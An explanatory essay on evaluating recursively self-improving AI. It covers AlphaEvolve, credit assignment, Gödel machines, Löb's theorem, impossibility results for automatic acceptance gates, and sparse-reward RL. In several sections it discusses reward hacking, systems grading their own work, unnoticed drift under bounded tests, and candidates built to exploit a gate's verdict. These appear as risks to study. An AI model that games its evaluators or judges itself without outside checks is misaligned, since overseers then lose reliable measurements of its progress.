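# Why it is hard to tell whether a self-improving AI has improved: late outcomes, partly right decisions and self-judgement

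## The self-improvement loop and three obstacles to scoring it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to make a better version of itself, which is then better at making the next. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes his claim that this would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to control it. In that passage Good does not ask how anyone, including the machine, would know that a new machine is better than the old one, although every step after the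 first machine depends on knowing this.

For decades there were few examples of self-improving AI. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from around 1980, rewrote its own rules of thumb. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which would change itself only after proving that the change would be beneficial, was a design on paper. Today parts of the process are ordinary engineering. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says that no such system exists yet. But by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged. Anthropic also tests each new model on the same task, in which Claude must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average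 speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People were still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, uses a stricter definition. A gain counts as recursive improvement only if it strengthens the system's capacity to produce later gains, so repeated optimisation alone is not enough. Existing systems do keep useful changes, and in limited settings they get better at producing the next ones, but no study has established reliably accelerating improvement. The stricter definition makes scoring harder because evaluators must judge both whether the new version is better and whether it is better at improving. The second result arrives at least one round after the first.

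### The loop and its parts

A self-improving system proposes a change to itself, tests the change, keeps or rejects it, and starts again from whatever it kept. It may change code, the instructions and tools around a model, the training data, or the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training.

The test needs an evaluator, meaning anything that turns a proposed change or a piece of work into a score or a verdict. The keeping or rejecting needs a gate, the rule that accepts or rejects the change, such as "accept if the new version scores two points higher than the old". Often the score also feeds back into training, and then it is a reward signal: the number a learning system receives for what it did, which training pushes it to increase. A wrong score does different damage in the two places. At a gate it lets in one bad change. As a reward signal it trains the system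 to do more of whatever earned the wrong score. (With enough attempts, a search against a gate will find the evaluator's mistakes too.)

Most scores are also proxies, measurable stand-ins for what we care about. How much this matters depends on how far the score can diverge from its target as the system optimizes the score.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, sort self-improving systems by what each system changes and who validates the change. Nearly all the papers concern what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a fixed external evaluator judges whether the system has improved. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also rewrites the criteria for that judgement.

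### An easy case: AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has all of these parts. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a user supplies a starting program, with markers around the parts that may change, and a scoring function that gives any candidate program one or more numbers, where higher is better. The controller draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, puts its code and scores into a prompt with some other past programs, and asks a language model for an edit. It applies the edit, runs the scoring function on the result and saves the new program to the database with its scores. Programs that score well become parents themselves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the loop to natural selection, with the language model as the source of mutations and the user's function as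 the measure of fitness. The language model itself does not learn during this process, because the scores determine only which programs shape later prompts.

Google's engineers used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel (a small specialised program) that multiplies matrices when Google trains its Gemini models. A large multiplication has to be cut into tiles that suit the chip's memory, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, neighbouring operations and details of the compiler. Engineers usually either search again for every new shape or write a rule by hand, which is slow expert work. AlphaEvolve instead evolved a rule, which was scored by the kernel's actual running time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The engineers collected realistic matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half out of it as a held-out test. The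 rule determines only how to cut up the multiplication, so a bad rule could make the kernel slow but could not make its answers wrong.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering (weeks, according to the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025)). The two percentages imply that this kernel took up only about a twentieth of training time, so a large gain on this one well-measured part shortened training only slightly. Still, Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits, so the system had shortened the training of its own successors. Novikov and colleagues call such gains "moderate" and say that the feedback from one version of AlphaEvolve to the next takes months.

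Scoring was easy here because running time is available quickly, is a single number, and is measured by a clock that gives the same reading whoever wrote the rule. An average can hide a matrix shape on which the new rule is slower, but more timing would reveal it. Scoring was slightly harder in a second Google project, in which AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centres, because the score came from a simulator running on historical records instead of from the machines themselves. The engineers tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen, rolled it out, and then measured the real machines. The measurements confirmed the simulated gain, and the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise sit idle. If the simulator had been wrong, the engineers would have found out soon, from measurements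 in the same units.

All this depends on having an automatic evaluator, and Novikov and colleagues name this requirement as the main limitation. It remains even as AlphaEvolve is used more widely. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports that Google has since opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers, who define the evaluation function themselves.

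### A hard case: the successor's training recipe

A training recipe specifies which texts a model learns from and in what proportions, the settings of the learning algorithm, and the practice tasks and their rewards. Suppose a research agent, an AI system that plans and runs experiments, must choose a change to the recipe for its own successor. It proposes replacing a tenth of the web pages in the training data with the current model's worked solutions to mathematics problems.

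The agent can test the worked solutions on a small model within days. But the developer wants a better successor, and the full training run ends months later. By then the recipe includes dozens of other changes, so even if the successor turns out well, it is hard to tell how much the worked solutions contributed.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many earlier decisions caused a later success or failure. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, stated it in 1961. A game of chess ends in a definite win or loss, but the players make a vast number of decisions along the way, and the result does not show which of them caused it. If there were a million decisions, each could be given a millionth of the credit. Minsky granted that this works where the decisions are nearly independent of one another, but added that machines built that way are correspondingly weak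 at solving problems. His cautionary example was Richard Friedberg's attempt, in the late 1950s, to make a machine learn to write programs of 64 instructions. The machine ran random programs, and each success raised the chance that the same instructions would reappear in the same positions. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky thought the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do something together, so rewarding instructions one at a time teaches the machine very little. Changes to a training recipe can depend on each other in the same way. The worked solutions might help only in combination with a different learning rate, and either change alone might look useless.

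Even with a perfect answer to the credit question, the agent's decision would be hard to grade. The developer might train the successor with and without the change and find that the worked solutions improved its mathematics, made its prose somewhat worse, and would have done more good if there had been half as many. Rewarding the decision would encourage the agent to use too many again, but penalising it would discourage a sound idea.

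Another obstacle is that the model may end up grading its own work. Someone has to read the logs, decide whether the gain in mathematics is real and weigh it against the loss in prose. Agents produce experiments faster than people can read them, so the developer has good reason to give this work to a model, and the most readily available one is the model that proposed the change and wrote the worked solutions. A mistake it cannot detect in its own mathematics would then affect the data, the proposal and the verdict. Minsky described the general danger in 1961, when he warned that a machine that learns to reward itself can become independent of its trainer, and that its values may then drift.

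Anthropic has published a measurement that comes fairly close to this situation. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions where a human researcher had gone off on a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic points out that it chose moments where the human's step left room for improvement, so these figures do not compare models with people in general. Another weakness is that the judge, also a Claude model, knew where the human's step had led but had to guess where the model's would have led.

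### The argument and its three conclusions

The worry about self-improving systems can now be put as three premises.

1. The decisions that matter most for improvement show their results late, mixed with the results of many other decisions.
2. Many of these decisions are partly right, so that a single score for the whole decision rewards its errors or punishes its merits.
3. When no outside measurement arrives in time, a judge has to supply the score, and in a self-improving system that judge may be the very system under change.

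People draw at least three conclusions from premises like these: that self-improvement will stall, that it will be slow and costly to train, or that it will go wrong without anyone noticing. These conclusions are easy to confuse, but each requires different additional assumptions.

The conclusion that self-improvement will stall also requires that further progress depend on decisions nobody can score in time, and that no easier measure can substitute for those scores. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues along these lines that recent gains owe much to training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that skill at such problems may not carry over to the rest of research. It cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on the research questions of papers not yet published, and the human researchers then graded the attempts. The agents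 could build the experimental setup but did not recognise when an approach had failed. Anthropic grants that more computing power and data might not produce a great researcher's judgement, but considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve, which has not yet levelled off. It answers the separate objection that choosing problems matters most by saying that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which models already do well. The two sides therefore disagree less about the premises than about how much of AI research they cover.

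The conclusion that training will be slow and costly requires much weaker assumptions. Late outcomes and partly right decisions are enough to support it, even if every judge is honest and competent. Late and noisy results are still informative, so a developer could train one or more pairs of successors that differ in a single change and learn a little from each pair, but each answer would take a full training run.

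A self-improving system can go wrong unnoticed mostly because it judges itself. The loop continues and the scores keep rising, while the system gets no better, or gets worse in ways that nobody measures. This can happen through reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. It can also happen without reward hacking, if the judge shares the system's mistakes.

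Measurements from outside the loop could distinguish these outcomes. In a stall, the loop's own scores and the outside measurements both flatten. If training is merely expensive, both keep rising, but each gain costs more. If the system is going wrong unnoticed, its own scores rise but the outside measurements do not, so anyone who looks only at its own scores would think it was succeeding. Evidence that AI research is speeding up, which forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on, therefore counts against a stall but does much less to rule out hidden errors.

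### Ranking the evaluators

The problem is worse for some changes than for others, depending on which evaluator is available. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators in four levels, listed here from most to least reliable.

| Evaluator | What gives the verdict | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof checker or a type system | Applies to few tasks |
| Execution feedback | Running the work: tests, compilers, benchmarks | Work that passes the tests can still be wrong, and people or systems eventually game any fixed benchmark |
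| Learned judge | A reward model, or a language model that gives an opinion | Limited by the judge's own competence, and itself a target for optimisation |
| Intrinsic signal | The model's own confidence, or agreement among its answers | The cheapest signal and the easiest to game |

In this vocabulary, a verifier is an evaluator whose approval guarantees the property it checks, and a judge is an evaluator without such a guarantee. Evaluators lower in the table are less reliable but cover a wider range of tasks. AlphaEvolve worked in the top two rows, and one of its edits, which sped up the code for attention, a core operation of language models, shows the difference between them. During the search, the engineers compared each candidate with the original code on random inputs. Human experts confirmed only afterwards that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The agent with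 the training recipe gets execution feedback about its small model, but it has at best a learned judge to assess whether the same change will help the successor.

Chen and colleagues observe that the systems with the strongest demonstrated self-improvement use evaluators from high in the ranking. They call this "a qualitative pattern we observe throughout the corpus, not a measured law". Their caution is reasonable because three quarters of the papers date from 2026 and a single annotator did the classifying. Subject matter may also explain part of the pattern, since proof checkers and tests exist mainly for mathematics and code, where language models might be strong for other reasons.

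The survey does report one more direct test, *Mirror Loop*, in which models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside feedback. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, and a single verification step in the third round increased it again. This fits the ranking, but the study measured change rather than quality, and a model that had already reached a good answer would also stop changing it.

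The ranking does not cover thinking of a research direction, which Chen and colleagues separate from judging one. Evaluators do the judging, and researchers have begun to test how well models do it. On *SoundnessBench*, a set of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, all twelve leading models tended to be too optimistic about whether a proposal was sound. Thinking of a direction comes earlier, because every evaluator in the table scores an answer to a question that someone has already chosen. A flawless evaluator could show the agent that worked solutions are better training data than web pages, but not that the agent would now do better to change something other than the data mix.

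## Requiring proof before a change is accepted

A formal verifier usually guarantees a narrow property, such as that two programs give the same answers. If a gate could require a proof of improvement itself, nobody would have to wait for outcomes, because the proof would cover the whole future. A change with good and bad parts would pass only if the good outweighed the bad. The system could even judge its own changes, since checking a proof is mechanical and a proof with a gap fails no matter who wrote it.

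### The Gödel machine

The classic design for such a gate is the Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer with a limited lifetime whose goal at every moment is to maximise *u*, the expected sum of the rewards it has yet to receive. Its starting program combines a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, with a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, the environment as far as the designers know it, the goal *u*, and the starting program itself. A program can contain its own description, as programs that print their own source code show. The machine changes itself in four steps.

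1. While the solver deals with the world, the searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives each of them a share of the available time.
2. Such a program can also write a candidate rewrite of the machine. It builds its proof from instructions that only ever add an axiom or a valid inference, so an invalid proof cannot arise.
3. A checking instruction tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem. This is a statement that switching to the candidate at a certain future moment yields a higher *u* than leaving the program as it is.
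4. If that moment has not yet passed, the machine waits for it and then hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite all of the software, including the proof searcher.

The target theorem, that switching now is better than leaving the program as it is, must account for everything the searcher might still find, because the searcher keeps running if the program is left alone. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal given its goal and axioms, provided that the axioms are consistent. He also explains that such a machine needs proofs because testing how well one way of behaving works over a lifetime takes the whole lifetime, so the machine could test only one by experiment alone.

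Real systems can rarely supply such proofs. To justify replacing a tenth of the web pages in its successor's training data with worked solutions, the research agent would need an axiom that defines a better successor, axioms about how people will use it, and a derivation of the billions of weights each recipe would produce. Nobody can write down the axiom that defines a better successor, and the only known way to find out the weights is to train the model. Schmidhuber handles uncertainty about the world by adding the standard axioms of probability, since *u* is already an expected value. But the axioms would still have to contain enough knowledge about training to show that one expected value is higher than the other, and researchers do not have that knowledge.

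Schmidhuber considers some proofs easy. For example, a machine might prove that doubling the speed of one of its own subroutines is worth the moment it takes to install the change, without calculating either value of *u* exactly. Such a change saves time without altering the results of the computation, whereas a new training recipe is meant to change what the successor does. AlphaEvolve's faster attention code was a change of the easy kind, but even there the experts confirmed only that the answers were still correct, and the speedup was measured by timing the code.

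Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must pass over improvements whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber thinks this matters little, because people cannot do much either where no proof exists. He seems to overlook that engineers routinely accept changes on experimental evidence, and that most progress in AI has come from changes nobody proved to be improvements.

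*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, calls the Gödel machine the "theoretical ceiling" of self-improvement. The machine's practical descendants test their changes instead of proving that they help. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) describes one of these, a coding agent that edits its own code, and reports that an agent's benchmark score does not match its potential for further self-improvement.

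### Trusting a successor

Even if proofs were available, another difficulty would arise when a change keeps the proof requirement, so that the successor also acts only on what it can prove. To show that the change is good, the machine has to show that the successor's later decisions will be good, and it cannot do so by working through them one at a time. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if the machine could predict what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would be no smarter than the machine. They call reasoning about smarter successors "Vingean reflection", after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds more intelligent than theirs.

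Such reasoning has to be abstract. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its moves, or they would have been world-class players themselves, but they knew from its code that it was trying to win. In 2015 Fallenstein and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviewed work that uses formal proof to model this kind of knowledge. *New report* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the review, acknowledges that real systems are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but calls proof the best formal model available.

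The obvious abstract argument that a successor will act well needs a premise the machine cannot prove, which is that whatever its theory proves is true. The argument also assumes that the successor uses the same theory and acts only on what it proves. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that a formal theory can prove "if this statement is provable in the theory, then it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. For example, proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would amount to proving that the theory contains no contradiction, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory of this strength can prove that about itself. Adding the missing premise as an axiom for every statement does not help, because the enlarged theory is then inconsistent and proves everything, including that the worst possible rewrite is the best.

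In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They were looking for agents that approve building very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

The obstacle blocks even modest changes. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a safe default action and a clever component that it does not trust. The component may suggest another action, with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof fails. Anyone who believes the theory's theorems can see that this agent does at least as well as its default. But the agent cannot use the same argument to approve a successor with the same safeguards, because the argument assumes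 that the theory's theorems are true, and Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving this within the theory.

A Gödel machine has the same problem, and another that arises because its default is to remain a Gödel machine. It cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that it is an inconsistent machine, which could prove anything and might happen to adopt the best possible policy. It therefore cannot prove that a rewrite would do strictly better than staying as it is. Fallenstein and Soares object that a consistent machine may never find a target theorem. Their objection is compatible with Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which assumes consistency and describes what follows once the machine has found one.

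An agent can also trust its successors too much. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves the agent unchanged. It reasons that waiting is fine because its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it. This "procrastination paradox" depends only on each version's confidence in the next one's reasoning, not on formal logic. A self-improving system that kept leaving a difficult safety check to its more capable successor would make much the same mistake.

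Researchers have found several partial answers:

- **A ladder of theories.** Each theory can prove that the one below it is trustworthy. An agent that starts on the seventh rung can approve a successor that uses the sixth, but after seven rewrites it reaches the bottom and can approve no more.
- **Trust in a restricted class of statements.** Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each can vouch for the next, provided that the statements concern something a computer could check up to any given time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by then". An agent can then justify any number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented related methods in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs.
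- **Probabilities instead of proofs.** Paul Christiano devised an early version, which *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduces. According to Fallenstein and Soares, it turned out to suffer from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is the most developed theory of probabilities for mathematical claims. Ordinary probability theory unrealistically assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a reasoner knows exactly which elaborate contraption is inside a box but still cannot work out which of two chutes a ball will leave by. A logical inductor gives each mathematical statement a probability and keeps revising it so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits at its expense. In the long run it becomes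 confident that its axioms produce no contradiction in proofs up to any length it can compute, and it comes to trust its own later probabilities. This is close to the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for provers. But the guarantees hold only in the limit and concern beliefs, so they do not provide a rule for accepting changes.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not constrain probabilistic reasoners, and they sketch the first results on when such a reasoner would leave itself unmodified. In one result, the agent chooses its whole policy in a single computation, so it never has to trust a successor it cannot predict. In another, it decides one step at a time, but the proof assumes that the agent already believes its own decisions are good, which Demski and colleagues call "a bold and unjustifiable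 assumption". Both results are about stability, and an agent that does not want to change itself avoids bad changes but also does not improve.

It is unclear how much the Löbian obstacle matters outside logic, since people predict their own behaviour well enough to make plans, and engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs. Soares and Fallenstein are cautious because, if a system becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, everything depends on how well the first version reasoned about its successors. They also point out that people already use formal logic where they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software. The obstacle does not weaken a gate that accepts changes based on test results, because such a gate never offered certainty.

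### No automatic gate is right about every change

A gate could run tests or consult a reward model instead of requiring proofs, or it could combine methods. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic gate can be right about every possible change.

They treat an AI system as a program. The true score *J* is the program's real quality, whether or not anyone can compute it. In their main example, which is deliberately simple, *J*(*p*) is 1 if program *p*, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The gate *V* is also a program. It takes the current system *p* and a candidate *q*, always stops, and returns 1 to accept the candidate or 0 to reject it. Ideally the gate would have two properties.

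- **Soundness:** if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1, then *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). The gate never makes a false promotion, which means accepting a change that is in truth no improvement.
- **Completeness:** if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), then *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1. The gate never turns a real improvement away.

Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so that *J*(*p*) = 0, and let *q* be a candidate that performs well if the gate rejects it and badly if the gate accepts it. When *q* runs, it first computes *V*(*p*, *q*), the gate's verdict on *q*. It then outputs 0 if the verdict is "accept" and 1 if the verdict is "reject". Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way, and *q* always stops because the gate always stops.

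If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and *J*(*q*) = 0. The gate has accepted a candidate that is no better than *p*, so it is not sound. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and *J*(*q*) = 1. The gate has missed a real improvement, so it is not complete. A gate must either accept or reject, so every gate fails on at least one candidate.

The argument applies to any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and rates at least one program above another. The candidate imitates the worse of two such programs if the gate accepts it and the better one if the gate rejects it. Moser and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, in which a search procedure can read the code of whatever generates the proposals and only has to find one improvement if the proposals contain any. The generator can still defeat the procedure by proposing a candidate whose behaviour depends on the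 procedure's choice.

Moser and colleagues accept that their result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given property, if the property concerns what they compute and some programs have it while others do not. For a fixed *p*, being better than *p* is such a property. Moser and colleagues add an explicit candidate that uses the gate against itself, and the result about search, which Rice's theorem does not cover.

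The theorem still applies if the gate uses randomness or the developer hides its code. If a gate tossed coins and erred at most a third of the time, another program could work through all the possible sequences of tosses, compute the exact probability of acceptance and accept whenever it is at least one half. That program would be a gate without randomness that never errs, which the theorem rules out. If the developer hid the gate's code, a proposer could no longer deliberately build the candidate that defeats the gate, but that candidate would still exist, and a proposer that saw enough acceptances and rejections could learn to predict the gate. The theorem does not cover human reviewers, because it applies only to procedures that a computer can carry out and that always stop. It therefore leaves open whether people can do better, and gives no evidence that they do.

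A gate that demands proofs is sound but not complete. Moser and colleagues show that, for their simple score, any gate with a fixed sound proof system misses infinitely many real improvements. Running the new system *q* until it outputs 1 proves that *J*(*q*) = 1. It is harder to prove that *J*(*p*) = 0 for the old system *p*, because this may require a proof that *p* will run for ever without answering, and no fixed set of axioms settles all such cases. The Gödel machine faces a similar difficulty when it has to prove that staying as it is would be worse.

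### What bounded tests restore and what they miss

Ordinary gates run a candidate for a fixed time and consider a fixed number of proposals. Moser and colleagues replace the true score with a bounded one, which is 1 if the program outputs 1 within *T* steps and 0 otherwise. The gate can then run the current system and each proposal for *T* steps, and return the first proposal with a higher bounded score. Generating each proposal also needs a time limit. With these limits, the procedure always stops, returns only proposals that raise the bounded score, and finds one if any exists within the limits.

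The self-referential candidate scores 0 here because it runs out of time. To compute the verdict on itself, it has to run the gate, which takes longer than *T* steps because it runs many candidates for up to *T* steps each.

These guarantees cover only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of changes in which every step raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. For example, a benchmark could have six tasks and a time limit, with the true score counting all correct answers and the bounded score only those that arrive in time. The AI's first version solves every task, but always after the time limit. Each update brings one late answer within the limit and makes another late answer wrong.

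| Version | Correct in time | Correct but too late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is perfect by the bounded score accepts all three changes, and the system then solves half as many tasks as it did at the start. With 2*k* tasks instead of six, *k* accepted changes raise the bounded score from 0 to *k* and lower the true score from 2*k* to *k*.

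No step in this chain involves an attempt to deceive the gate. The loss occurs beyond the time limit, which the gate does not test. Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit for each round and occasionally testing with a much longer one, which would reveal the lost answers. It is an open question how fast such drift can grow when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests. The remedy also assumes that the developer knows which limit to relax. For the agent with the training recipe, the bounded score comes from a few days of tests on a small model, and the longer test would be a full training run.

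### From the worst case to ordinary systems

The impossibility theorem guarantees that, among infinitely many programs, each gate has one fatal candidate, but it gives little indication of how often an ordinary gate errs. A gate could fail on that candidate and be right about everything a real search proposes. Similarly, Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide for all programs whether they eventually stop, yet engineers still prove that particular programs stop. Schmidhuber makes the same point about Rice's theorem, which concerns infinite domains, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its life. Moser and colleagues say that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement, or useful gates for restricted settings.

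A real system comes closer to the worst case if its candidates can respond to the gate. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tile sizes had no way to do this. An agent can do it if it writes arbitrary code, reads the test files and sees which of its earlier changes passed. It does not need to run the gate inside itself, because a good guess about what the gate will accept works almost as well. For such an agent, observed cases of reward hacking are better evidence of danger than the theorem.

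A developer who requires proof may not lose much by missing some improvements. A proof requirement that rejects some good changes but never accepts a bad one still allows steady progress, as long as other good changes can be found and proved. But the changes with provable benefits are mostly speed-ups and similar repairs. The decisions that matter most for a successor, such as what to train it on, cannot be proved to be improvements, so a developer who insists on proof has to give up changes of that kind. A developer who accepts test results instead risks drift, which can happen if a test leaves something out, even without an adversary or self-reference.

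Generating candidates without any knowledge of the gate's verdicts would block the self-referential construction. Moser and colleagues call this a strong restriction, and it would hinder a self-improving system because a search like AlphaEvolve's makes progress by using earlier scores.

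## Why late outcomes make a poor reward

A developer who cannot get proofs and distrusts short tests could wait to reward the research agent until people are using the finished successor. The reward would then arrive months after the agent decided to replace a tenth of the web pages with worked solutions. It would measure what the developer cares about, including the losses that short tests miss.

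Late outcomes make a poor reward mainly because of four things that come with delay, rather than the delay itself. If each decision led to a clear result three months later and nothing else happened in between, the agent could learn as much from that result as from an immediate one.

There are few outcomes to learn from. A developer that finishes four full training runs a year gets only four results, whereas AlphaEvolve could time a new rule for its kernel soon after writing it.

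Other decisions add noise, since each of the dozens of other changes to the recipe also moves the result up or down.

The outcome also depends on what other people did in the meantime. A competitor's release can make a good successor look disappointing, and another team's work can make a bad recipe look good. More data will not correct for this if the other people's actions tend to coincide with the decision. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, proves that it may then be impossible to tell from the records even whether a decision helped or hurt. To adapt the proof to the training recipe, suppose that the agent uses worked solutions exactly when another team has lowered the learning rate, and that every successor turns out well. It could be that worked solutions always succeed and web pages would have failed at the lower rate, or that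 web pages always succeed and worked solutions would have failed at the higher rate. The records would be the same in both cases, however many there were. To find out which is true, the developer would have to go back to the same starting point and train once with each kind of data.

Finally, the agent may have changed by the time the verdict arrives. A newer model might write better solutions, or might already know the mathematics they teach, so the verdict applies to its predecessor. The usual training methods also assume that the current model produced the actions it learns from. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that older game-playing systems could learn from old records, but that language models are extremely sensitive to stale ones. Even tiny numerical differences between the copy of the model that acts and the copy that learns can make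 training collapse. In theory, a developer can correct for staleness by weighting each old action according to how likely the current model would be to take it, but some of these weights become so large that they also make training unstable.

More parallel runs would supply more outcomes and average out the noise. But the agent would still change before the outcomes arrived unless the developer froze it, which would pause self-improvement until then.

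### One reward for every step

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses variants of one rule, the policy gradient. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the start to the verdict. At each step *t* the model is in some situation *s*ₜ and picks an action *a*ₜ with probability *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ), which depends on its weights *θ*. After an episode with total reward *R*, the simplest form of the update, which OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization* derives, is:

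*θ* ← *θ* + *α* · *R* · Σₜ ∇ log *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

Each term ∇ log *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, and *α* sets the size of the move. *R* is outside the sum because it is the same number for every step. In practice the algorithm first subtracts an average reward from *R*. The update then makes every action in an episode more likely if the episode's reward was above average, and less likely if it was below.

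If the agent makes nine sound decisions and one bad one, and the successor performs worse than hoped, the update discourages all ten equally. Zhang describes the same problem in agents that use tools: after a wrong call at the third turn, dozens of correct steps receive the same penalty as the mistake. In one set-up for software tasks, agents used about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

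The rule still works given enough episodes, because a decision that helps will turn up more often in successes than in failures, and one that makes no difference will gain and lose about equally often. Stanford's course notes, *Policy Gradients*, describe the estimate as unbiased, meaning right on average, but usually high in variance. A standard refinement ignores any reward that came before an action, since the action cannot have caused it. This helps in a game that awards points throughout, but not for the agent with the training recipe, whose only reward comes after its last step.

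### At most one bit per verdict

If the verdict is only pass or fail, there is also a limit on how much any learning method can get out of it. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If an episode succeeds with probability *p*, its verdict carries on average

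−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

A pass-or-fail verdict carries the most information, one bit, when the system's probability of success is 0.5. When the system succeeds only 1% of the time, a verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, because failure was almost certain beforehand. A verdict on a month of work carries no more information than a verdict on a single guess with the same chance of success. Ten verdicts can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, so if one decision among a thousand determined success, the agent would need about ten verdicts to identify it even with perfectly arranged trials, and more otherwise.

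Ord compares this with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token there supplies about three bits for most of the training. Reasoning models of 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens before each verdict, and Ord estimates a million for tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By Ord's reckoning, the information available per hour of training therefore falls by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. For projects that last a month, Ord quotes the software engineer Steve Newman: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." (Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of AI rest partly on a similar idea, that training costs more when each useful piece of feedback takes longer to arrive.)

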